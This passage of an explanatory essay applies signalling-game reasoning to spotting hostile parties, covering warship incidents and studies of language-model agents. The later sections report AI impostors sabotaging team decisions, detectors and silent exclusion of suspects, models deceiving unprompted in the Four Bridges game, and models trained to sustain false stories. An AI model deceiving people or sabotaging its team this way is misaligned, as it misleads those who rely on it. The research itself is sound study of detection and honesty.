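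With these payoffs, each extra percentage point of false alarms raises the expected loss per party by 0.095, and each extra point of detection lowers it by 0.05. The observer should therefore accept more false alarms only if each extra point brings more than 1.9 points of detection. Stopping parties that refuse at least once, instead of only those that refuse twice, adds 32 points of detection and 18 points of false alarms. This is about 1.8 points of detection per point of false alarms, slightly too few to be worthwhile.

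The gain per point is the steepness of the curve, and it equals the likelihood ratio of the response that the observer has started to act on. With a single order, imitation reduces it like this:

| Hostile parties that obey | Detection rate if the observer stops all refusers | Points of detection per point of false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 8 |
| 50% | 50% | 5 |
| 81% | 19% | 1.9 |
| 90% | 10% | 1 |
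| 100% | 0% | 0 |

If hostile parties obey 90% of the time, the curve is a straight diagonal, and the observer would do as well by stopping parties at random. But hostile parties don't have to obey that often. In the equilibrium with imitation, they obey 81% of the time, which lowers the gain to exactly 1.9, where the observer no longer benefits from stopping refusers.

### When hostile parties are rare

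Suppose nobody pretends, but only 0.5% of approaching parties are hostile. Of every 10,000 parties, 50 are hostile and 9,950 are benign. After one order, 40 hostile parties and 995 benign ones refuse, so the probability that a refuser is hostile is only 40/1,035, or 3.9%, well below the threshold of 9.1%. Stopping all the refusers would avoid a loss of 4,000 from misses but add a loss of 9,950 from false alarms.

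The order is as good a test as before, but the observer now needs 19.9 percentage points of detection to offset each point of false alarms, and the order provides only 8. When fewer than about 1.2% of parties are hostile, a single refusal doesn't justify stopping anyone.

A second refusal would raise the belief that the party is hostile to 24%. If the benign failures all come from broken radios, however, the belief would drop to 3%.

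### How a costlier false alarm changes the other side's behaviour

Now suppose 5% of parties are hostile again and do imitate benign ones, but a false alarm lowers the observer's payoff by 20 instead of 10. In equilibrium, the observer still stops 20% of refusers, even though it has more to lose from a false alarm, and the hostile parties change their behaviour instead.

The threshold rises from 9.1% to 16.7%, so the observer is now indifferent when there is one hostile refuser for every five benign ones instead of one for every ten. Hostile parties therefore refuse 38% of the time, up from 19%. The observer stops the same share of refusers as before, because that share depends only on the hostile party's payoffs, which haven't changed.

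Doubling the loss from a false alarm also doubles the detection rate, from 3.8% to 7.6%, because more hostile parties refuse. The false alarm rate stays at 2%. The higher detection rate offsets the greater loss from each false alarm, so the observer's expected loss is still 5. If the loss from a false alarm were more than about 53, the observer would never stop a refuser, and every hostile party would refuse openly.

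Raising the penalty for a miss from 100 to 150 has the opposite effect, reducing the share of hostile parties that refuse from 19% to about 13%.

If hostile parties didn't notice that false alarms had become more harmful, and still refused only 19% of the time, the observer would let through everyone who refused.

### Jamming or ordinary interference

*Detecting Stealthy Jamming Attacks in UAV Networks* (Ba, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies a game of this kind to swarms of drones. A drone's radio link to a partner has deteriorated, and a nearby drone may be either a legitimate one whose signal leaks into the same frequencies or a jammer imitating one. The defending drone observes only the quality of its link, and can carry on as before or ask its partner to transmit at higher power. Boosting the power when the neighbour is harmless is a false alarm, and failing to boost it against a jammer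 is a miss.

The response differs from stopping a ship because it has a price of its own and does some good even when the suspicion is wrong. Both effects enter the threshold, which is

Boosting is worthwhile when the probability that the approaching party is hostile exceeds (power cost + false alarm loss − benefit of boosting if benign) ÷ (false alarm loss + miss loss + extra benefit of boosting if hostile).

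In the standard settings, the false alarm loss is 1.2 and the miss loss is 6. These losses alone would give a threshold of 16.7%, but the full formula gives about 28.5% for the two power levels that are hardest to tell apart. Doubling the false alarm loss raises this to 38.8%, and doubling the miss loss lowers it to 15.5%. Ba and colleagues assume that 35% of neighbours are jammers, so if the two types looked identical, the defender would boost its power with the original losses but not with the doubled false alarm loss.

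The study considers only equilibria in which nobody randomises, so a jammer can't respond to more harmful false alarms by jamming openly more often, as hostile parties do in the running example. In simulations, the study's defender outperformed defenders that always boosted, never boosted or used a fixed cut-off for link quality. But the standard settings make the defender's task easier, because a jammer can't pass for a legitimate drone. The four combinations of type and power level give four different readings, the closest being 0.58 and 0.52, and the model has no measurement error.

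### Three encounters at sea

Real observers have to estimate all of these quantities in a hurry. Three cases involving American warships show how differently this can go wrong:

| | USS Stark, 1987 | USS Vincennes, 1988 | USS Cole, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching party | Iraqi fighter | Iranian airliner | two men in a small boat |
| Probes | two radio challenges, after the first missile launch | nine radio warnings and a radar beam | none |
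| Response | no reply | no reply and no turn | friendly gestures |
| How the crew read the approach | the jet would fly past | an attacking fighter | a harbour service boat |
| Result | miss, 37 dead | false alarm, 290 dead | miss, 17 dead |

### USS Stark

On 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles in the Persian Gulf. An American radar plane had reported the jet to the ship more than an hour earlier, according to the US Naval Institute.

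The investigation record released by the US Navy (2018) shows how little the crew did to find out what the pilot wanted. The officer in charge of the operations room assumed that the jet would pass no closer than 11 nautical miles, and the watch prepared to collect data for a routine report. When the jet was 43 miles away, a sailor asked for permission to send the standard warning, and the officer told him to wait. About two minutes later the jet turned towards the ship, and nobody in the operations room noticed. The first missile was already in the air when the crew sent its two radio challenges.

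The assumption had some basis. Iraqi jets often hunted ships in the Gulf, and two had done so that morning. Before the Stark entered the Gulf, a briefer had told its officers that a deliberate attack on an American warship was unlikely, but that an indiscriminate one was a significant danger. But a radio call takes almost no effort, so a low prior probability of attack was a poor reason not to make one.

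By Iraq's account, the pilot himself had acted on a false alarm. The Los Angeles Times article *Iraq Declares Stark Was Inside War Zone; Pentagon Denies It* reports that he felt sure the target was inside the zone that Iran had declared closed, and was therefore Iranian or helping Iran. American tracking data put the ship well outside that zone. If he did make this mistake, an early call from the ship could have helped mainly by telling him whose ship it was. The Navy's briefer gave this as the reason for ships to announce themselves to unknown aircraft.

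We can't tell whether the pilot would have listened. His superiors said he understood English and was monitoring the international radio channel, according to the Los Angeles Times (1987). The Stark sent its two late challenges on the military distress frequency.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled flight to Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas and headed towards the ship. Iran's air force shared the airport with airlines. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs the seven minutes before the ship fired.

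The Vincennes and a nearby frigate, USS Sides, sent the aircraft nine warnings, five on the military distress frequency and four on the international one. Several included instructions to change course. The captain of the Vincennes also ordered his crew to point a fire-control radar at the aircraft. Airliners normally have no equipment for detecting the beam, so a benign party could not have responded to this second probe.

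The aircraft did not answer or turn. An operator had picked up a military identification code, possibly from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, and labelled the flight an F-14 fighter. An officer then told headquarters that the aircraft had ignored a challenge, although the crew knew only that it hadn't replied.

The investigators concluded that the pilot probably wasn't listening to the international distress frequency, because he was busy with the climb and talking to two sets of air traffic controllers. The US Naval Institute adds that even if he had heard the warnings, he might not have realised they were for him. In a later report, the Navy found only one transmission clear enough for him to tell, which the Sides made 40 seconds before the launch. It seems to have included the code that the airliner's transponder was sending. Most of the other warnings described the aircraft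 by its course, speed and altitude.

The order to turn away was an excellent probe in one respect, because an attacker could hardly imitate a benign pilot by obeying it without abandoning the attack. But a benign pilot might also fail to obey, having missed the warnings. If attackers never obey and benign pilots miss the warnings 10% of the time, failure to obey is ten times as probable from an attacker. If benign pilots miss them 90% of the time, the ratio is only 1.1, and failure to obey is almost worthless as evidence. Repeating the warnings adds little if the pilot is on another frequency.

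The Navy had hardly any experience of how airliners respond to challenges. In the month before, American ships in the area had issued 150 challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. In June, a British Airways pilot landing at Dubai had acknowledged a challenge from a warship, turned as directed and had a near miss with another civilian aircraft. Obeying an order that seems harmless to the observer can therefore endanger a benign party.

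On the morning of the shooting, an Iranian military patrol plane answered a challenge from the Vincennes and promised to keep away, a benign response that the airliner did not give. The crew still suspected the patrol plane of guiding an attack.

The captain of the Sides also ordered warnings and got no acknowledgement, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, but he judged the aircraft to be no threat. He considered how close it would come to his ship, the limited ability of F-14s to attack ships, the absence of radar signals from the aircraft, and what earlier flights had done. His position was easier because the aircraft wasn't flying straight at him, but he also seems to have given the silence less weight.

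The investigators listed the attack on the Stark among the reasons for the decision to fire. After that missed threat, commanders had received revised rules stressing that they need not wait until someone shot at them, which made a false alarm more likely.

The investigation cleared the captain of negligence, given what his crew had told him and how little time he had. In the last minute they reported that the aircraft was descending, but the ship's data show that it climbed throughout. In the running example, a false alarm is only a tenth as bad as a miss. When stopping a party means firing missiles at what may be an airliner, the two errors may be about equally bad, which would put the threshold at about 50%.

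Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, recommended that ships include the transponder code in their warnings. Benign pilots would then have been more likely to respond, so silence would have been better evidence of hostility. General George Crist, his superior, rejected the proposed wording because he thought the revised warning already in use was adequate.

### USS Cole

On 12 October 2000, two men brought a small boat alongside the destroyer USS Cole, which was refuelling in the harbour of Aden, Yemen, and blew the boat up. They had made friendly gestures as they approached. The crew was expecting rubbish collection boats, mistook this one for another of them, and did not challenge it, so they had no refusal to interpret as a sign of hostility.

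Friendly gestures are as easy for a bomber as for a rubbish collector, so they were almost no evidence of intent. An order to stop 100 metres away would have been a much better test, because attackers who needed to reach the hull couldn't obey it and still carry out their attack, while a rubbish collector would have lost only a few minutes. But the order would have protected the ship only if the sentries had been ready to act on a refusal within seconds, in a harbour full of ordinary boats.

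### Warning a team about an impostor

An obvious remedy after an attack like this is to tell everyone to be more suspicious. *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) measured the effect of such a warning on a team of AI agents.

Four copies of the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro play chess together against a computer opponent. For each move, they receive four candidates of differing quality, discuss them and vote. In some settings, one of the agents is an impostor that argues for a weak move. The score is a chess program's assessment of the final position in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The study covers 14 settings of 20 games each, all with the same 20 openings. These are the median scores in nine of them:

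| Defence | No impostor | Strongest impostor |
|---|---|---|
| none | +198 | −284.5 |
| a warning that one agent may be an impostor | +46.5 | +145 |
| a detector's report, shown before the vote | +93 | +30.5 |
| both the warning and the report | +33 | +31.5 |
| the suspect silently excluded | not tested | +262 |

When there was no impostor, the warning removed most of the team's advantage over a single agent playing alone, which scored 0. The agents treated a possible impostor as a certain one. They accused honest colleagues, and some accused themselves. They also produced 57% more reasoning. But against the strongest impostor, the warning turned a clearly lost position into a good one.

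Whether to give the warning therefore depends on how common impostors are. Let f be the share of games with an impostor, and treat the medians as if they were averages. The warning loses 151.5 points in games without an impostor and gains 429.5 in games with one, so it breaks even when

f = 151.5 ÷ (151.5 + 429.5) = 26%.

This is the threshold formula from the running example, with a loss of 151.5 for a false alarm and 429.5 for a miss. A weaker impostor does less damage, so the warning helps less. Against the study's early impostor, the warning raised the score from −116 to +72, which puts the break-even point at about 45%.

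The 26% break-even point is rough, because medians don't combine the way averages do and 20 games per setting is a small sample. The warned team scored almost 100 points more with the strongest impostor than with none. This gap may be luck, since the warned agents chose the best candidate 66.9% of the time in both settings. Le Mercier and colleagues suggest instead that suspicious agents work together better when they can agree on whom to blame. If a warned team's true score is the same in both settings, at the midpoint of about +96, the break-even point falls to 21%.

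The study's significance tests don't settle the question either, because they combine the final score with three other measures, including how much the agents reason before voting. A significant result therefore needn't mean that the scores differ. The experiment also used only one language model and one task, and Le Mercier and colleagues caution against generalising from it.

### Informing the team or removing the suspect

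The study's detector is a much smaller language model that reads the discussion without joining it and estimates the probability that each agent is the impostor. Showing the agents these estimates before they voted worked about as well as warning them, in that both break even at a similar impostor frequency (25% for the estimates). The estimates did less harm than the warning when there was no impostor, but also less good when there was one.

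The agents often misread the report. In games without an impostor, it correctly gave nearly every agent a zero probability of being the impostor, but agents took this to mean that nobody was under suspicion, as intended, in only 28% of readings. Other times, they took a zero to mean that a colleague was good at chess, or even that the colleague was the impostor. Some agents that had also received the warning reasoned that they must be the impostor because everyone else had a zero.

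Reports that cleared an agent's colleagues made it defer too much to the majority. Among agents that had recommended the best move against the majority, 31% switched to the majority's choice at the vote when there was no report, and 85% did so after seeing a report that cleared their colleagues. Such a report made the team play worse even though it contained no false alarms.

In the last setting, no agent saw the detector's estimates. If the estimated probability that an agent was the impostor rose above 50%, the system removed that agent for the rest of the game without telling the others. The median score against the strongest impostor was +262, slightly better than the +198 of a full team with no impostor, though Le Mercier and colleagues treat the two as equivalent. The system removed the impostor in 89% of games, after seven moves on average, and removed an honest agent only once across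 all games.

The comparison somewhat favours exclusion, because in the exclusion setting the same agent was the impostor throughout the game and one detection was enough. In the other settings, the role passed to a randomly chosen agent each turn, so removing a suspect would have helped little.

The more important gap is that nobody tested silent exclusion in games without an impostor, so we don't know how much its false alarms would lower the score. A team with one weak but honest player scored +91, which is 107 less than the full team. If silent exclusion lowered the score by that much in games without an impostor, it would break even when about 16% of games had one. The true figure is probably lower, because the detector rarely suspected honest agents.

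## How language-model agents infer hidden types

The chess-playing agents in the last section often misread a detector's correct report. An observer can also read a refusal correctly but end up far too confident, or hold exactly the right belief and still make the wrong decision.

Researchers can test language models for each of these failures separately. They can ask a model for its belief at any point in a game, and with some models they can also examine the internal computation.

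### Beliefs that models don't use

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) compares information decoded from a model's internal state with the model's statements and actions. It tests three open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, on three games. In the simplest, the model repeatedly plays a two-action game against an opponent with a fixed random strategy, which it has to infer from past moves. The other two are a small version of poker and The Chameleon, a hidden-identity game.

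The researchers trained a simple statistical predictor, or decoder, to infer the hidden fact from the numbers in a middle layer of the network, just before the model chose its action. For four of the five hidden facts, the decoder was more accurate than the model's own answer. To check whether the decoder had done the inference itself, they trained the same kind of predictor on the raw history of the game. This second predictor came close to the decoder's accuracy only for the opponent's strategy, which is little more than a count of past moves, so the network must have done some of the inference for the harder facts.

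In some games the opponent was one of two types. When the types differed only in how often they chose each action, the larger models' beliefs about the type were right more than 75% of the time. When each type's behaviour changed between two kinds of round, accuracy fell below 65%. When the model had to work out each type's behaviour from its payoffs, accuracy was no better and sometimes close to guessing. This last task most resembles a real encounter, because nobody tells the observer how often hostile parties obey.

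Sobotka and colleagues also checked whether beliefs followed Bayes' rule, under which each observation should change the log odds by the log of the likelihood ratio. In the repeated game, the beliefs decoded from Llama changed by about the right amount at first and by too little later. The correlation between actual and correct changes in decoded beliefs fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 of the repeated game and by the third turn of the other two games. If an observer in the running example changed its log odds by only half as much as it should, a refusal would raise its belief to 13% instead of 29.6%.

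The opponent's first and latest moves were easier to recover from Llama's internal state than those in the middle. Sobotka and colleagues point out that an opponent could exploit this by behaving well at the start and end of a relationship and badly in between.

The gap between the models' beliefs and actions was larger than these errors would suggest. In about 95% of the repeated games, the models would have earned more by playing the best reply to their decoded beliefs. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the best possible play scores 100, Llama scored 34 but would have scored about 97 by playing the best reply to its decoded belief. Part of the gap arose because the models preferred whichever action was labelled "A". Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed the models' choices but didn't reliably improve them.

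The prompt told the models to reply with a single letter, so they couldn't first compare the payoffs in writing. It is also unclear how much a model's choice depends on the belief that a decoder finds in its internal state. When the researchers pushed that state towards a different belief, behaviour in the repeated game moved the expected way about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With a newer model, GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between stated beliefs and actions mostly closed in games with two actions but reappeared in games with three. The gap may therefore be partly due to older models answering without reasoning first.

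### Confidence at the moment of action

Some AI agents act alone when they report high confidence and ask a person when they don't. This makes sense only if the reported confidence is accurate when the agent acts. Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, tested the accuracy of a language model's confidence in a chess variant where a player wins by capturing whichever piece secretly holds royal status. From the fourth turn, each player can occasionally transfer that status to another piece without telling the opponent. On every turn, the model chose a move and gave probabilities for which opposing piece was royal.

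Joshi looked at captures where the model had given the captured piece a probability of more than one half:

| Model | Captures of the royal piece |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1 of 62 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 of 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7 of 24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, allowed longer answers | 4 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 8 |

Flash-Lite's result came from two batches of games, with 0 of 22 correct in the first and 1 of 40 in the second. The other samples are so small that the differences between them could easily be due to chance.

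Perhaps nobody could have found the royal piece, so these results don't show that Flash-Lite was bad at finding it. No method that Joshi tried, including a purpose-built tracker with access to the game's internal state, reliably did better than giving every remaining piece the same probability. Pieces open to capture are also less likely than others to be royal. Flash-Lite's mistake was to give overconfident probabilities. Their average squared error over all captures was 0.145, compared with 0.020 for equal probabilities.

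An observer facing a good imitator should likewise stay close to its prior when the responses reveal little. A model that can't do this will stop innocent parties while highly confident that they are hostile.

A good result can hide the error. In one game, Flash-Lite gave a 70% probability that the royal piece was on one square and 20% that it was on another, then captured a piece on a third square for ordinary tactical reasons. The captured piece was the royal one, so the model won.

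*MafiaScope* (Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev, 2026) found overconfidence in a social game too. In Mafia, a hidden minority know one another, and the other players try to vote them out. After every public message, the software queried a copy of each agent for its private view of the others and kept the answers out of the game. In 30 games played in Russian by a DeepSeek model, agents outside the Mafia made 722 role assessments with at least 80% confidence. These assessments had an average confidence of 89.6%, but only 61.4% were correct.

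However, these agents usually acted on their beliefs. They voted for their top suspect 86.3% of the time, compared with 23.5% for random voting. The repeated games showed the reverse pattern, probably because voting for a top suspect requires no calculation, while replying to a random strategy requires comparing expected payoffs.

A single stated belief is a noisy measurement. When Karpov and colleagues asked the same question five times at each of nine saved moments, 47% of the pairs of answers disagreed.

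### Proving honesty without helping the impostor

In The Chameleon, every player except the chameleon knows a secret word from a public list. Each player in turn says a single word, and then they vote on who the chameleon is. If they identify the chameleon, it can still win by guessing the secret word. A word that proves its speaker knows the secret can therefore also help the chameleon guess it, much as a recognition signal stops working once intruders have overheard it.

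Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu (2025), in *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?*, prove that the honest players do badly if their words reveal either too little or too much about the secret. If their words hardly depend on the secret, they can't recognise each other, and with N players they win little more than one game in N. If the words clearly depend on it, the chameleon can work out the secret, and the honest players' chance of winning falls exponentially as the number of players grows.

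A strategy in between does better: each honest player rules out a few of the remaining words but never the secret one. The chameleon has to do the same without knowing which word is secret, and gives itself away if it rules that word out. With four players and 15 words, the honest side wins at least 33% of games this way, compared with 23% if its players say nothing informative and always vote for the first player.

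Language models did much worse than either. In 100 games with four players and 16 words, GPT-5 playing against itself identified the chameleon 64% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Its honest players still lost every game, because the chameleon guessed the secret word whenever it was caught. No other model won more than 11% of its games as the honest side. GPT-4.1, playing the chameleon, could guess the secret word about 85% of the time from the first honest player's word alone.

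The 64% shows that GPT-5 can pick out an impostor, but it may overstate GPT-5's skill. When honest players choose such revealing words, an impostor who doesn't know the secret is likely to stand out, at least if they speak early. GPT-5 was also the better impostor. Each of the other five models caught GPT-5 less often than it caught a copy of itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, caught GPT-5 35% of the time and its own copy 57% of the time.

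The models mostly failed at choosing what to say. Asking Llama to be more cryptic reduced how often a caught chameleon guessed correctly from 86% to 68%, and altering Llama's internal state reduced it to 48%. The honest side still won only 11% of those games. Karabag and colleagues suggest that the models underestimate how much others can infer from their words.

### Lies are not the same as hidden types

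*WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the game Werewolf to measure lying and lie detection separately. Each game has two werewolves, four villagers, a Seer who can check one player's role each night, and a Doctor who can protect one player. The werewolves kill a player each night, and everyone debates whom to expel during the day. After every statement, the speaker privately records whether it was deceptive, and the other players judge whether it was.

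Agarwal and colleagues report that werewolves deceived in 31% of their turns and that the other players' judgements were only 52% accurate. They conclude that models lie more readily than they detect lies. However, their numbers are inconsistent. The summary mentions 7,320 statements, but the detailed results cover 324. In those results, 56 of the werewolves' 74 statements are classed as deceptive, which is 76% rather than 31%, and the listed judgements give an accuracy of 57% rather than 52%.

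The listed judgements support the claim that detection was poor. Listeners flagged 57% of deceptive statements and 44% of honest ones, so a flag was only 1.3 times as likely after a deceptive statement as after an honest one. This ratio is close to the 1.2 for people and too low to change the observer's decision in the running example. Because speakers classed most of their own statements as deceptive, a listener that flagged every statement would have been right 72% of the time.

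Better lie detection would have done little to expose the werewolves, because a deceptive statement was almost no evidence of the speaker's type. Villagers classed 71% of their own statements as deceptive, nearly the same share as the werewolves did, since hedging and leaving things out also counted as deception. Listeners were also at least as suspicious of the Seer and the Doctor as of the werewolves. Both roles have honest reasons to hide what they know, as does a military operator carrying out a lawful inspection in secret.

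Werewolves won 70 of the 100 games, villagers won 10, and 20 had no declared winner. The rules favour the werewolves, so their success is weaker evidence of skill than it seems. If the players had expelled someone at random every day, the villagers would have won about 23% of games, even without the Doctor's help.

These games also differ from an approach at sea in ways that limit how far their results apply. Players know how many impostors there are, so each starts with a belief of about 30% that any other player is one. A model that does well from that starting point could still raise far too many false alarms where 95% of parties are harmless. Talking also takes no effort, so lying is no harder for the hostile type than telling the truth is for everyone else. Ordering a ship to change course tests what it does rather than what it says, and a wrong response can get people killed.

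### When the model is the imitator

A language model can also play the approaching party, perhaps for a good purpose. In scambaiting, defenders pose as gullible victims to keep scammers talking until they reveal the bank accounts they use to collect money. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) models the scammer as the observer. After each exchange, the scammer sees a green, yellow or red signal and uses Bayes' rule to update their belief that the victim is genuine.

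Quitting a conversation reduces the scammer's payoff by 20. If it leaves a real victim too early, it also gives up a possible payment worth 100. If it stays with an impostor, it loses 5 per turn and may reveal an account. When 30% of its contacts are impostors, the scammer reveals an account in 23% of its conversations with them and gets money from 53% of real victims.

The scammer quits sooner as impostors become more common, abandoning under 1% of conversations when 5% of contacts are impostors and 78% when 80% are. The number of accounts it reveals per 1,000 contacts therefore peaks when about 45% of contacts are impostors. Scamming stops being profitable when the share of impostors reaches somewhere between 55% and 60%, so defenders who want to ruin scammers need more impostors than defenders who want to collect evidence.

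These figures depend on the assumed payoffs and come from computed strategies on both sides, so they are not evidence of how well language models would play. Satyam and colleagues also conclude that impostors come out ahead when imitation and detection improve at the same pace. But on the path they call equal pace, imitation is higher than detection at every step after the first, ending at 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1 while detection reaches only 0.5. There is also no reason to think that a step on one scale is as hard to achieve as a step on the other.

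*Playing Along* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models can maintain a false story while someone checks it. For example, the attacker, played by Gemini 3 Flash, might know an employee's division and want to learn her department and team. The defender knows all three but isn't told what the attacker already knows, and it tries to get the attacker to leave believing a false answer. The attacker can check the defender by asking questions whose answers it already knows. It lowers a trust score when it catches a contradiction and ends the conversation if the score reaches zero.

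When the attacker had some prior knowledge, GPT-5.4 fooled it 27% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 34%. Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, fooled it 13% of the time before training and 42% after. When Qwen lied without considering what the attacker knew, it succeeded only 4% of the time.

Rewarding Qwen only for correctly estimating the attacker's knowledge, not for fooling the attacker, raised its success rate to 41%. A good imitator apparently has to infer hidden facts too, namely what the observer already knows.

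Questions whose answers the observer already knows are strong probes, as long as the other party can't tell which ones they are. In one variation, the attacker pretended to know more than it did, and Gemini 3 Pro's success rate as the defender fell from 34% to 21%. But another defender, a version of Qwen trained only to fool the original attacker, did better against the bluffer, succeeding 46% of the time instead of 34%.

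Xiao and colleagues assume that the other party is always hostile. Their defender never has to decide whether it is talking to an innocent person, so the results don't show how often it would mislead one.

### What prior to give a language model

In most of these games, the prompt assigns the hostile role. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026), a study of Werewolf played in Chinese, warns that role labels aren't verified intentions and that deception in a game role differs from real lying. A model told to play a werewolf is following instructions when it lies, but an observer meeting an unfamiliar agent needs to know how often it would deceive without being told to.

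*Four Bridges* comes closer to measuring this. In its game, every agent scores most by having a safe room to itself, and one agent knows which room is deadly. That agent is not told to deceive the others, but it did so in 73% of 392 games. The rate ranged from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. The developer was a poor predictor of the rate, since the three GPT models ranged from 6% to 90%. The more capable models in a family were no more honest than the others.

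The study defines deception broadly. Grok 4.6 mostly stayed silent or went along with a plan that put someone else in the deadly room, while the two Claude models usually proposed that room to another agent. The prompt also asked agents to maximise their scores and told the informed agent that its knowledge was secret, so the game rewarded keeping quiet. The deception rates are probably a poor estimate of how often the same models would deceive someone in ordinary use.

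Even so, the spread matters for an observer's prior, and finding out which model it faces can be worth more than a probe. Suppose these rates replace the 5% share of hostile parties in the running example, and nobody imitates. If the party is a model that deceives 90% of the time, the observer's belief that it is hostile is still 67% after an obeyed order, far above the 9.1% threshold, so one order can't change the observer's decision. If the party is GPT-5.6 Terra, the observer should let it pass without a test. An observer that didn't know which model it faced and used the average of 73% would keep stopping Terra until Terra had obeyed three orders.

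The rates are also uncertain because each model was the informed agent in only 49 games. Terra's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 17%, which includes the threshold.

A deception rate measured in one situation may not hold in another. In a second version of the game, all four agents learned from the prompt that one of them knew which room was deadly. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate dropped from 90% to zero and Claude Opus 5's from 100% to 18%, while Claude Fable 5's and Grok 4.6's stayed high. The remaining deception was more blatant. Agents made false statements about a room's safety or their own knowledge in 42 games, up from one, nearly always by denying that they knew which room was deadly.

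Other agents also became much more likely to listen to honest ones. When the informed agent was honest, somebody entered the deadly room in 0.4% of games, down from 88%. The warning to the chess teams did harm when there was no impostor, but the announcement here was always true, so the experiment didn't test the effect of a false one.

Developers can also change how often a model deceives. Qwen3.6-27B deceived in 86% of its games before honesty training and 6% after it, although this was in a version of the experiment with different opponents. An observer that relies on a model's past record therefore needs to know whether the developer has retrained it since.
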